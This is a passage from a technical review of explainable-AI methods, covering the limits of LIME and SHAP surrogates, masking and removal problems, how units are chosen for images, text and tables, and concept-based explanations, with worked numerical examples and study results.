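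Rudin's second argument, that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs, is harder to answer. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

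Three invented cases show how this can happen. Suppose a model receives only a person's age, and in the data age happens to go together with membership of group A or B:

| Age | Group | Model's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 0.8 |
| 40 | B | 0.2 |
| 60 | B | 0.2 |

A linear surrogate with an intercept, a weight for age and a weight for group A can fit these scores exactly only with an intercept of 0.2, a weight of 0.6 for group A and a weight of zero for age. It gives all the credit to group, which the model never receives, and none to age, the model's only input. A program that changed age and group separately would avoid this mistake, because changing the group alone would leave the score at 0.8. Surrogates fitted to real rows and SHAP scores that use the conditional rule can still be wrong in this way.

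Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This is a good name for masking claims from methods based on presence vectors, as long as readers know that most of the predictions are for altered copies of the input.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a surrogate works differently from the model and sometimes disagrees with it, but argues that this doesn't prevent it from giving real understanding. Science often uses *idealizations*, deliberate misrepresentations that make something easier to understand. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, but students still learn something true about pressure and volume from it. A well-known model of food sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, but it still helps explain why sharing is beneficial.

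Fleisher sees the same benefits in LIME. It is simple enough to follow, it sets unimportant features to zero so that users can ignore them, and it focuses on small changes to the input, which are often the ones that matter to users.

The comparison is weakest on the last two points. Physicists can add the missing interactions to the gas law and check that they hardly matter at low pressure. A zero from LIME, however, may mean only that the unit fell outside the limit of ten, that its effects in different combinations cancelled out, or that the removal proxy looked like the original. LIME also doesn't concentrate on small changes to photographs, since its default settings remove about half of each picture.

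Sullivan similarly objects that Fleisher shows that these methods aim to pick out the features that make a difference, but not that they succeed. Some idealizations fail. In a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, for example, deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. This shortcut made the model easier to compute but put too much of the blame on farms, and it was later dropped.

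To distinguish good simplifications from bad ones, Sullivan adapts an *elimination test* from the philosophy of science. If $I$ is the set of units that an explanation treats as irrelevant, removing any of them should leave the decision unchanged:

$$f(x \text{ without } Y) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } Y \subseteq I.$$

The first "not bad" classifier shows how an explanation can fail. SHAP gave "bad" a score of zero, so the test removes it. The probability that the review is positive then falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which changes the decision if the classifier's threshold is 0.5. "Bad" was therefore relevant, and an explanation that leads readers to ignore it is a poor idealization.

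Applying the test in full takes a lot of computation. If a photograph has 50 regions and the explanation keeps ten, there are about $10^{12}$ subsets of the other 40 to remove, so in practice one would have to sample them. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had used the test. The 2026 brain-scan study by Sridhar and colleagues came close, because it checked whether the top-ranked features were enough to preserve the model's confidence.

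Like a deletion test, an elimination test that uses the explainer's own removal proxy can't detect a misleading $v$. Fleisher's defence has the same problem. Physicists test the gas law on real gases, whereas LIME compares its surrogate only with the model's outputs on masked copies. The defence can therefore excuse some fitting error, but it doesn't excuse masking error until someone has checked the explanation against ordinary inputs. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree and can be manipulated, and that they may not yet produce well-supported models in many uses.

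Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare surrogates to scientific models, but draw a more cautious conclusion. Newtonian physics is good enough for most engineering and fails at very large and very small scales, which causes little trouble because engineers know its limits. To use a surrogate in the same way, people have to know where it is reliable, where it fails and where nobody has checked. An expert debugging a model may know this, but a rejected loan applicant probably won't, and may mistake a rough local approximation for a description of how the bank decides.

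For such people, Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer *contrastive* explanations, such as "with an income of £35,000, you would have got the loan". This statement comes from a direct query to the model, so it involves no approximation. It can still be unhelpful, because many changes would reverse the decision and the applicant may be unable to make the one described.

Fleisher agrees that contrastive explanations are promising, but thinks that the resemblance of surrogates to scientific models is a reason for confidence in them. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that approximations can be extremely useful to people who understand their limits. How useful surrogates are therefore depends largely on whether readers understand those limits, which experiments would have to test.

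### How people read these explanations

Two of Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments had encouraging results. They recruited people without machine learning expertise through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In the first, participants compared explanations from two newsgroup classifiers and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Each version of the test had 100 participants, who each saw six documents with up to six highlighted words per document. They were generally good at picking the classifier that did better on web pages, although its accuracy on the newsgroup posts was lower.

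In the second experiment, ten people read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words it should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated the step, ending with 250 classifiers. With the better of two ways of choosing examples, people removed about 200 words over each sequence of retrained classifiers, and accuracy on the web pages rose. Each person took 3.6 minutes per round on average.

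Participants could do both tasks without interpreting a score. They only had to notice that a word such as "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, and the web pages then showed whether their suspicions were right. Explanations are most useful as a source of ideas to test.

Image explanations have done less well when people had to work out why a model went wrong. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers to guess which wrong label an image classifier had given. Visual explanations didn't reliably help, and could do harm when the classifier had probably confused similar-looking objects or relied on the background. The students in the wolf study did notice a classifier relying on the background, but they had taken a machine learning course and the flaw was obvious. The researchers acknowledge that the Mechanical Turk workers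 may also have found the task harder because several explanations could interfere with one another.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence about misreading. Users in the study seemed unaware of explanations' limitations and drew general conclusions from facts that held only in particular cases. They were overconfident about information they had read into an explanation, and they were more likely to misread highly comprehensible explanations in this way.

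These results favour Mittelstadt and colleagues' caution over Fleisher's confidence, at least for non-experts. They also suggest why "because of the snow" is a risky sentence. It is much easier to read than the masking claim in the table because it leaves out the conditions that would stop a reader from generalizing.

Ease of use is therefore a poor measure of an explanation, as the small *LIMETREE* pilot study also suggested. Sullivan recommends that user studies ask people what they think an explanation is for and what its limits are.

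### What a report should state

A score means little unless readers can tell which experiment produced it. Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers attribution methods in general. For explanations built on presence vectors, the essential details are:

- *Units.* How the program divided the input, and how many units there were. For an image, this includes the segmentation algorithm and its settings.
- *Replacement.* What the model received when a unit was off, such as a particular shade of grey, a mask token, or values from a named dataset under the marginal or conditional rule.
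- *Sampling.* How the program chose presence vectors, how many it used, and how much the scores varied between runs.
- *Kernel.* The weighting formula, the width and the distance measure, without which the width means little.
- *Fit.* How well the surrogate predicted outputs for presence vectors that it hadn't been fitted to, and which vectors those were.

The report also has to state which output the scores explain, because a score for a probability can differ greatly from a score for log-odds. Sarpong and Commey also ask that it disclose any rescaling or thresholding of the displayed scores. Otherwise, a heat map that shows only the ten strongest regions can suggest that the rest had no effect.

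A report on the invented wolf photograph could fit in a short paragraph:

> We explained the probability of "wolf" for one photograph, divided into 40 regions. We drew 1,000 presence vectors, keeping each region with probability 1/2, and weighted all samples equally. We painted missing regions mid-grey. The surrogate's $R^2$ on 500 new vectors was 0.62. The bottom-left region scored 0.30 (0.27 to 0.33 over ten runs). When we filled missing regions with their mean colours instead, its score fell to 0.04.

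The last sentence matters most to someone deciding whether the model relies on snow. The narrow range over ten runs shows that 0.30 is a stable result for grey paint, but the fall to 0.04 shows how much the result depends on choosing grey. Sarpong and Commey don't count such a difference as a failure in itself, because scores from the two fills measure different things. They object when researchers don't say which reference they used, or present a score that depends on it as the only correct one.

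In their example, the report on a credit model with 14 columns names 1,000 rows from the training data as the source of replacement values and specifies the marginal rule. It also warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the scores may understate their joint effect. A loan officer who reads only the column ranking could not know this.

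## Can the units be chosen to follow the model's behaviour?

A program can choose units that follow the model's behaviour by querying the model first and then grouping inputs that produce similar outputs. The usual methods divide a photograph by colour, a text at its spaces and a column at its quartiles, without checking whether the model's output changes at those boundaries. If one unit covers inputs with very different outputs, no surrogate fitted to it afterwards can distinguish between them.

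Sokol and Flach propose judging the units separately, before fitting a surrogate. Their test is for tables, where bins divide the rows into cells.

### Scoring cells by their impurity

Ideally, the model gives every row in a cell the same output. When the outputs are class labels, Sokol and Flach measure how far a cell $H$ falls short by its *Gini impurity*:

$$L(H) = \sum_c p_c\,(1 - p_c),$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the cell's rows that the model assigns to class $c$. The impurity is 0 if all the rows are in one class, and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two. When the outputs are scores, Sokol and Flach use the average squared distance between the outputs and their mean. They then average over all the cells, giving larger cells more weight:

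$$Q = \frac{\sum_i |H_i|\,L(H_i)}{\sum_i |H_i|}.$$

Here $|H_i|$ is the number of rows in cell $i$, and a lower $Q$ is better. When $Q$ is zero, any two sampled rows in the same cell get the same output, so the details the cells leave out do not affect the output for those rows.

Suppose eight food products contain 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75 g of sugar, and a model labels a product "healthy" if it has less than 30 g. Four ways of dividing the products give these scores:

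| Division | Healthy and unhealthy products in each cell | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 5 | 0.469 |
| Quartile bins | 2 and 0; 1 and 1; 0 and 2; 0 and 2 | 0.125 |
| Quartile bins turned into on and off for the 25 g product | On: 1 and 1; off: 2 and 4 | 0.458 |
| One cut at 30 g | 3 and 0; 0 and 5 | 0 |

The quartile bins are fairly pure, but turning them into a single on/off unit makes them hardly better than no division. The cut at 30 g produces only two cells, both perfectly pure.

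A decision tree would find that cut, because standard training minimises the same quantity. At each step, the program tries possible cuts in every column and keeps the one that lowers the impurity most. Quartile bins depend only on how much sugar the products contain, so their cut points would be the same for any model.

The tree is built greedily, by choosing the best cut at each step even if a different one would allow better cuts later. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* addresses this by fitting a tree near the instance, converting it into a small neural network and adjusting all the cuts together. This is meant to improve the surrogate, but moving the cuts also changes the cells. The cuts become gradual too, so a row close to one can belong partly to both sides.

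### Trees against quartiles on real data

Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartile bins on four public datasets: wine and breast cancer, which have class labels, and Boston house prices and diabetes, which have numerical targets. In the global version, they used one division for the whole dataset. In the local version, they made a new division around each row, using only rows whose distance from it was at most 30% of the largest distance between any two rows.

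On all four datasets, trees reached comparable purity with far fewer cells. For the two numerical datasets, they report how many leaves (the tree's final cells) it took to beat the quartile grid:

| Data | Version | Quartile cells in use | Leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | Global | 441 | 80 |
| House prices | Local | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | Global | 428 | 224 |
| Diabetes | Local | 245 | 112 |

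These are the grids before any merging into on and off, which can only make them less pure.

The grids were pure partly because their cells were tiny. The diabetes data has only 442 rows, so if they occupy 428 cells, at least 414 cells contain a single row. A cell with one row always has zero impurity, whatever the model does, so low impurity is good evidence only when the cells are large enough to have been impure. The tree with 224 leaves has the same weakness, with about two rows per leaf.

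Sokol and Flach also used the true labels and prices in this experiment instead of a black-box model's predictions, and maintain that this doesn't affect the validity of the results. It probably doesn't change which method does better, since both had to match the same targets. But the number of leaves may be different for a real model. It may be lower because a model smooths out random variation in house prices, or much higher because a model's boundaries may run diagonally across the columns and need many more cuts.

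The test also favoured the trees because Sokol and Flach scored them on the data they were fitted to. A tree with one leaf for every row would have scored a perfect zero, while quartile bins don't use the labels. With a real black box, this is easy to fix by generating new rows, querying the model on them and computing $Q$ from its predictions.

Even large, pure cells can lead to a false explanation. In the earlier example based on Rudin's argument, a model received only a person's age, but the youngest person was also the only member of group A. Dividing the three people by either group or age gives an impurity of zero. The criterion can't show which division reflects the model's actual input unless the sample includes young people outside group A or older people in it.

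Unlike ordinary units, leaves can't be switched on and off independently. Every row falls into exactly one leaf, so a presence vector with one position per leaf always contains a single 1. For tables, *LIMETREE* suggests that a tree may remove the need for a separate interpretable representation, because a reader can follow the tree's own conditions. Sokol and Flach also describe how Friedman and Popescu had earlier extracted rules from a random forest and used them as on/off inputs to a linear model. Those rules can overlap, which makes their individual weights hard to interpret.

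### Why three bins may be enough

A presence vector merges all the bins except the one containing the explained product, so only the cut points on either side of that bin affect the vector. Ten bins for sugar would give the same vectors as three bins covering values below, inside and above the product's range, so Sokol and Flach conclude that using more bins is not necessarily beneficial.

Extra bins can distort a score, because LIME chooses among the switched-off bins with equal probability. In the earlier healthiness example, sugar scored zero because the outputs of 0.9 for the low bin and 0.1 for the high bin averaged 0.5, which was also the output for the product's own bin. Adding cut points at 10 g and 20 g creates three low bins and one high one. The average with sugar off rises to 0.7, and the score becomes −0.2, although the model and the product's own bin haven't changed.

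More bins can help if the program merges them by the model's output instead of by whether they contain the product. Sokol and Flach suggest letting one unit cover several ranges, even if they aren't adjacent. If a health model treats very low and very high blood pressure alike, one unit could cover both.

### Splitting images where the answer changes

An image explainer can start with large regions and subdivide only those that affect the answer. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, do this with a tool called ReX:

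1. Divide the photograph at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask the rectangles in every combination and record when the model still gives the original class.
3. For each rectangle, find the smallest combination that includes it, preserves the class and has no rectangle to spare. If that combination has $n$ rectangles, the score is $1/n$. A rectangle that is enough on its own scores 1, and two that are enough only together score 1/2 each.
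4. Divide the rectangles that matter into four again, and continue until the pieces are smaller than ten pixels or all four score the same.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting divisions, average the scores, and add pixels in order of score until the model returns the original class.

The last step leaves a small set of pixels that is enough for the model to give the same answer when everything else is masked. ReX needs only the predicted class, not a probability, so it works with almost any black-box model. It also doesn't depend on a segmentation algorithm, whereas LIME does and can't correct the regions if they turn out badly.

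On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet50 classifier, ReX's sets covered 3.3% of the picture on average. When Chockler and colleagues applied the last step to LIME's ranking of the regions, the sets covered 6.5%. The sets were much larger for a vision transformer, at 17% for ReX and 22% for LIME. ReX took about six seconds per explanation.

These results show that ReX finds small sets, as it was designed to do. But its regions depend on the masked-input function $v$, so masking can distort the choice of units as well as their scores. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare classifiers, acknowledges that virtually every image the tool creates is off-distribution. If the model classifies a photograph covered in black patches as a crossword, ReX may select a region merely because uncovering it breaks up the pattern.

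*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) uses both the picture's colours and the model's response to choose regions. Before querying the model, it merges neighbouring pixels into larger and larger regions, favouring small regions with little variation in colour, until the whole picture is one region. This produces a tree of nested candidate regions. It then works down from the top of the tree, each time splitting the region with the largest total score, so an unimportant sky can stay whole while a dog is split into head, body and legs.

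Each part's score is its *Owen value*, a version of the Shapley value for nested groups. When a region splits in two, the program measures each half's effect with the other half on and off, then averages the two results. This method needs a numerical output from the model but no access to its internals.

Rashid and colleagues tested the method on several real networks and on an artificial model whose output is the share of an object's pixels that are visible. The artificial model is a useful check because the right answer is known and masking can't make its output unreliable. The method generally did better than dividing the picture into rectangles, though some tests give higher scores to regions that match an object's outline, which favours a method that follows colour. In a study, 20 people ranked the method's explanations first in 51% of cases and LIME's first in 10%, which shows that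 they found the explanations helpful but doesn't show that the explanations were more accurate.

### Splitting and merging text

For text, the equivalent is to split between words that the model treats independently and keep together words whose effects depend on each other. In the second "not bad" classifier, the two words had an interaction of 0.7, which separate word scores couldn't represent. As a single unit, "not bad" raises the output from 0.5 to 0.7, and an additive surrogate with that unit is exact.

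*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) introduced HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly cuts a passage where the interaction is weakest. Another method, ACD, starts with single words and merges them. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) illustrates the difference with the sentence "it never fails to engage us". HEDGE first divides it into "it never" and "fails to engage us", while ACD merges "fails" and "to".

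In the survey's example, a neural network misclassified a sentence containing "never fails" because it did not capture the interaction between those two words. A person would keep the words together, but splitting them into separate units can show the reader this mistake, which units based on grammar would have hidden.

HEDGE's units are always unbroken stretches of text, so it can't pair "neither" with a "nor" six words later. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) removes this restriction by measuring how much one set of words changes the scores of another. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 50 words needs about 2,500. Computing each score with LIME would require many model queries, so the experiments mostly use a method that needs less computation.

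### Learning the groups

A program can also learn which parts of an input to group together. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) begins with a theorem about why single features are not enough. Suppose a model gives one point if units 1 and 2 are both present, and another if units 2 and 3 are both present. The model gives no points for any unit alone, so an additive formula that is correct for single units must score each one zero. The formula then predicts zero when all three are present, but the model gives two points.

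Two overlapping groups, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, solve this problem. Each adds one point when all its units are present, and together they match the output for all eight presence vectors. You et al. prove that any such formula with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups. Superpixels can't do this, because unit 2 would have to belong to two superpixels.

The theorem shows that good groups exist, but not how to find them. *Sum-of-Parts* trains one small network to choose the groups and another to weight them, while the original network $h$ stays fixed. For an image $x$, the new model's output is

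$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,h(g_i \odot x).$$

Each mask $g_i$ keeps about 20% of the picture's patches and sets the rest to zero, an operation written as $\odot$. The network $h$ makes a prediction from each masked picture, and $c_i$ is the weight of that prediction. The experiments used at most 20 groups.

The explanation adds up exactly to the new model's output because the output is computed from these groups. It also doesn't rely on a proxy for removal, since the masked pictures are the new model's actual inputs. However, the new model is not the one that somebody wanted to explain, and an explanation of it may not be true of the original. On a set of ImageNet photographs, the original network got 9.7% wrong and the new one 26.7%, though You et al.'s results were better than those of the other self-explaining models they tested. Training also requires labelled data and access to the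 network's gradients and internal layers.

The network that chooses the groups receives the whole picture, so it could learn to encode the class in the mask's shape, for example by selecting patches in a ring for every dog and a stripe for every cat. To check this, You and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the class from the masks alone. It was right 0.1% of the time, the same as chance, compared with 13.4% for masks based on one of the gradient methods. The masks therefore didn't encode the class in a form that this network could detect.

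The formula still doesn't explain how the second network sets the weights or what $h$ detects in each group. For example, a group that covers a dog's face might contribute 60% of the score because of the dog's eyes, fur or collar.

Learned groups can still be meaningful. Working with cosmologists, You and colleagues applied their method to maps of matter in simulated universes. Many of the groups corresponded to voids, which contain little matter, or to dense clusters. On average, voids contributed 50.7% to the prediction of the universe's matter density, and clusters contributed 34.0%.

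### Switches inside the model

Instead of dividing the input, a program can switch off features that the model has computed from it. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. Researchers developed *sparse autoencoders* to break these lists into simpler features, on the view that individual neurons often mix several concepts. The standard version, as described in *SAGE* (2025), turns the activations $a$ into a much longer list of features $s$, and then rebuilds the activations from it:

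$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(a - b_0) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \hat a = W_d\,s + b_d.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the tables of weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_0$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert s\rVert_1.$$

The first term makes the rebuilt activations accurate, and the second pushes most of the features to zero. A program can use the remaining features as units by multiplying them by a presence vector $z$, rebuilding the activations as $W_d(z \odot s) + b_d$, and running the rest of the network on them. The mapping back then produces hidden-layer activations instead of a new photograph or text.

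These units can represent properties that no image region contains. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports features that aren't tied to one part of the image. If the earlier "retro" classifier had such a feature for sepia tint, turning it off could remove the tint's effect without repainting any of the image. But those features are hard to name, because the usual method is to look at the image patches that activate a feature most, which may fail when the feature isn't localized.

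The method also requires access to read and change the model's activations while it runs, which users of commercial models rarely have. In addition, the all-ones vector gives $\hat a$, which only approximates $a$. Adding the difference back as a constant corrects this, but then part of the activations belongs to no unit. Switching off a feature can also give later layers a combination of activations they never received in training, which recreates the off-distribution problem inside the network.

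There is also no single correct list of features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) concludes. Researchers have to choose the number of features and the penalty $\lambda$, and different choices can produce different units for the same model.

### When units follow the model too well

Units that follow the model may mean little to a reader. A tree might produce the cell "sugar below 31.7 g, salt above 0.84 g and fibre below 2.9 g", which matches no familiar idea. In one photograph of a bus, ReX found that the rear tyre was enough for the answer "bus", but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. Chockler and colleagues accept such results because they think a good explanation should show what information the model uses, even if it isn't intuitive. That is reasonable for a developer looking for faults. Rounding the sugar cut to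 30 g may serve a customer better, and recomputing $Q$ would show how much this reduces purity.

Another approach keeps the learned units out of the final explanation. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) learns a new encoding of a table's rows, fits the surrogate to that encoding, and converts the weights back into scores for the original columns. Readers don't have to understand the learned units but can't check them.

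Choosing units that closely follow the model's behaviour can also hide its faults. Suppose a classifier outputs "wolf" only when an image contains both a wolf's face and snow. Their effects depend on each other, so a method that groups interacting parts would put them into one unit. The explanation would attribute the prediction entirely to that unit, and someone who saw the wolf highlighted might not notice that the snow was necessary. Separate units for the animal and the background would fit the model less well but make its reliance on snow easier to find.

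A low average impurity can also hide a small group that the model treats differently. For example, a bank's model might approve 990 applicants in a cell and refuse the other ten, all of them over 70. The cell's Gini impurity would be only 0.02, even though the model may be discriminating by age.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, show that someone could choose the units to make a feature look less important. They explained a model that predicts income, first with exact ages and then with 12 equal age ranges, each represented by its median age. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth most important, and the size of its SHAP score fell from 0.99 to 0.37, although the model was the same. Merging some racial categories reduced the importance of race almost to zero. They also designed an attack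 that searches for age ranges that make age look unimportant while hardly changing the predictions.

An age range looks like an ordinary, readable unit, so a reader has no reason to suspect it. An auditor should check each cell's impurity as well as the average across cells, and compare the model's outputs within a cell for groups such as older and younger applicants.

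## Can the units also mean something to people?

Units can mean something to people, but only if a person who knows a unit's name can predict what changes when the unit switches on or off. If a unit called "politeness" also responds to the length of a letter, readers will misunderstand its score even when the surrogate fits perfectly.

Units that closely follow a model, such as the cells of a decision tree, often have no familiar name. So researchers have tried starting from *concepts*, which are properties people already recognize, such as an object in a photograph or the tone of a text.

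### What "meaningful" requires

Whether a unit is meaningful depends on the reader. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give the example of "intraepithelial", a word that a doctor may need in an explanation but a patient may not understand. They call a representation interpretable if a particular person can correctly name its parts in their own words.

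They describe this as a game of *name transfer*. In this game, a person has a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, such as the colour, shape and size of an object in a picture. Turning a knob changes the picture, and the person watches how the machine's units respond. If turning the size knob changes only the third unit, the person can call that unit "size".

The game works if the units are *aligned* with the person's concepts. For concepts $H_1, H_2, \dots$ and a machine unit $M_j$, alignment means that

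$$M_j = \mu_j\bigl(H_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\bigr).$$

Here $\pi(j)$ identifies the one concept that unit $j$ depends on, and $N_j$ is random noise. The function $\mu_j$ must, on average, move in one direction as the concept increases. Without this condition, a unit could depend on size alone and still be unreadable, for example if small, medium and large objects gave it the values 2, 3 and 1.

Some mixing of concepts is harmless. A machine might record an object's position as a distance and an angle, while a person thinks of how far across and how far up it is. Each of the machine's numbers then depends on both of the person's concepts, but the pair still represents position. Marconato and colleagues extend alignment to blocks of numbers like this pair. They contrast these with a block that mixes nose shape with sky colour, which would be much harder to name.

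*Concept leakage* occurs when a unit carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. Suppose a network learns one unit for the shape of a white figure on a black background and another for its size. Neither unit should reveal where the figure is, but a second program that receives only such units can sometimes predict better than chance whether the figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner.

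Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the units $M$ help to predict something unrelated to their names, here the nearer corner $Y$:

$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\ln q(Y \mid M)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\ln r(Y)].$$

With two equally likely corners, the best guess without the units gives $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69. If a predictor using the units assigns 80% probability to one corner and is right 80% of the time, the first term is −0.50 and the leakage is 0.19, compared with zero for aligned units.

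A unit can match the "size" label on every test picture and still contain some information about position, so comparing units with human labels may not reveal this leakage. Binary units can leak information too. If a "tail" detector misses many dogs' tails but few cats' tails, the "tail" unit contains information about the species.

Besides a way to detect concepts, a presence vector needs a mapping back to the model's input that removes the named concept and changes nothing else. Building this mapping has turned out to be at least as hard as detection.

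### Groups that experts already use

For tables, the simplest concepts are groups of related columns. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) explains a random forest that used 134 monthly US economic indicators to predict whether the unemployment rate had fallen since the previous month. The dataset's documentation sorts the indicators into eight groups, including the labour market, housing and prices.

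Their surrogate is a decision tree that can test several indicators at each branching point. An older method, TREPAN, can combine any indicators at one point, while Concept Tree has to take them all from the same group. Readers can then follow the tree in terms of "labour market" or look up the separate indicators. The researchers also tried forming groups automatically from columns with a correlation of at least 0.9. Fidelity here is the share of new cases in which the tree agreed with the forest:

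| Conditions per branching point | Expert groups | Correlation groups | No groups (TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 71% | 74% |
| Up to 3 | 76% | 75% | 72% |
| Up to 5 | 73% | 71% | 71% |

These figures varied by 2 to 9 percentage points between test runs, so the grouping did not clearly worsen the results. The expert groups may have done worse with one condition because the tree could use each group only once on any path. The evidence that the trees are easier to read is weaker, since it is economists' judgement and not a test with users.

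Concept Tree needs no detector, because the list of columns defines each group. It draws extra rows and queries the forest on them, rather than switching groups off. To use the groups in SHAP, a program could replace all the labour-market indicators at once with those from another month. This would keep them consistent with each other, though not necessarily with the other seven groups.

### Concepts learned with a generative model

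Images have no columns to group. In *SurroCBM*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) train an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a short list of concept values, and a *decoder* that turns the list back into an image. After one concept value is changed, the decoder maps the new list back to an image. They train the system to rebuild the images, match the black box's outputs, keep the concepts statistically independent and use few of them in a small decision tree.

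The concepts have no names at first. To name one, a person varies a single value, looks at the images the decoder produces and decides what has changed. This is name transfer in reverse, because the person starts with the machine's values and looks for a familiar concept.

In the main experiment, the images showed three handwritten digits side by side. One learned concept changed only the second digit, and another changed only the third. For a black box that checked whether these two digits were equal, the method selected exactly those two concepts. Its tree agreed with the black box on 88.2% of images, or 94.5% after extra training on images from the decoder. Agreement was much lower for the sum of the three digits, at 51.6% before the extra training and 73.2% after.

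Digits are an easy case, because people already have a name for everything that varies in the task. Pan and colleagues named the concepts themselves and didn't test whether other people would choose the same names. Their concepts also have no natural "off" value. The third digit can change from 5 to 1, but to build a presence vector, someone would have to decide what it means for "5" to be absent.

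### Concepts inside LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP can use concepts without changing how they fit the surrogate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes Explain Any Concept, which takes its units for photographs from Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines objects, and fits a lightweight surrogate to each picture. SAM doesn't name the objects it outlines. Its successor from Meta, presented in *SAM 3* (2025), accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and finds every matching object, so a person can start by naming a concept.

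*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) replaces both mappings with large pre-trained models. Its framework, UnCLE, works with LIME, SHAP and two methods that produce rules. For a photograph, SAM finds the objects and an image generator paints out those marked 0. For a film review, one language model lists concepts that affect the review's sentiment, and another rewrites the review to contain the concepts marked 1 and none of those marked 0.

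The generators usually followed these instructions. Between 94.7% and 98.1% of the rewritten texts met the requirements, as did 98.1% of the edited photographs. But GPT-4o both chose the concepts and judged the results on two of the four text datasets. The check also covered only the requested concepts, so a rewrite could pass if it removed the right concept but also deleted half the review.

Liu and colleagues measured fidelity as how often an explanation correctly predicted whether the model would keep its answer on an altered input. On images, SHAP with UnCLE's units was right 83% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and dataset, while Explain Any Concept was right 74% to 85% of the time. On text, SHAP with UnCLE's units scored 82% to 87%, and TBM, the better of two earlier concept methods, scored 75% to 82%. The test inputs were altered at the level of concepts, which may have favoured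 a method that builds its own samples the same way.

In a user study of UnCLE, 18 graduate students saw a photograph with its explanation and then five altered copies. Their predictions that the model would keep its answer were right 72% of the time with UnCLE's rules and 64% with scores from Explain Any Concept. Their predictions that the answer would change were right 97% and 83% of the time. Both sets of explanations used concepts, so the study is stronger evidence for rules over scores than for concepts over superpixels.

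For language models, *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) makes a smaller change by scoring only content words that appear in ConceptNet, a large network of everyday concepts. This excludes words such as "the", but scoring single words can still miss qualities such as politeness, which often don't lie in any one word.

### Switching off politeness

To switch off politeness, a program has to rewrite the text. Suppose a shop's classifier estimates the probability that a complaint is urgent. It ignores politeness and simply starts at 0.3 and adds 0.01 for every word. A customer writes:

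> I'm sorry to trouble you, but my kettle arrived broken. Could you please send a new one? Thank you so much for your help.

A language model that has to remove the politeness might return the second text in this table:

| Text | Polite? | Words | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original complaint | Yes | 24 | 0.54 |
| "My kettle arrived broken. Send a new one." | No | 8 | 0.38 |
| "Please send a new kettle. Mine arrived broken." | Yes | 8 | 0.38 |

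The output falls from 0.54 to 0.38, so "politeness" gets a score of 0.16 even though the classifier doesn't use it. The rewrite also made the complaint shorter, and the length caused the whole fall. This is the removal problem again, but it is harder to notice than a black patch on a photograph because the short complaint looks normal and may well be in-distribution.

The third text shows the error because it is polite but the same length as the blunt version, and the output is the same for both. A researcher can run this check by hand for any side change they suspect, but they have to think of the change first.

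### Checking for side changes

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, automate the check. They ask a language model to rewrite a text so that one concept changes, then have it label all the concepts again. If $c_j(x)$ is the label of concept $j$ in the original and $c_j(\tilde x)$ its label in the rewrite, they accept the rewrite only if the target concept $i$ changed as intended and

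$$\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\bigl[c_j(\tilde x) \neq c_j(x)\bigr] \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is 1 or 2. The sum counts the other concepts that changed. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback on what went wrong and can try up to five more times.

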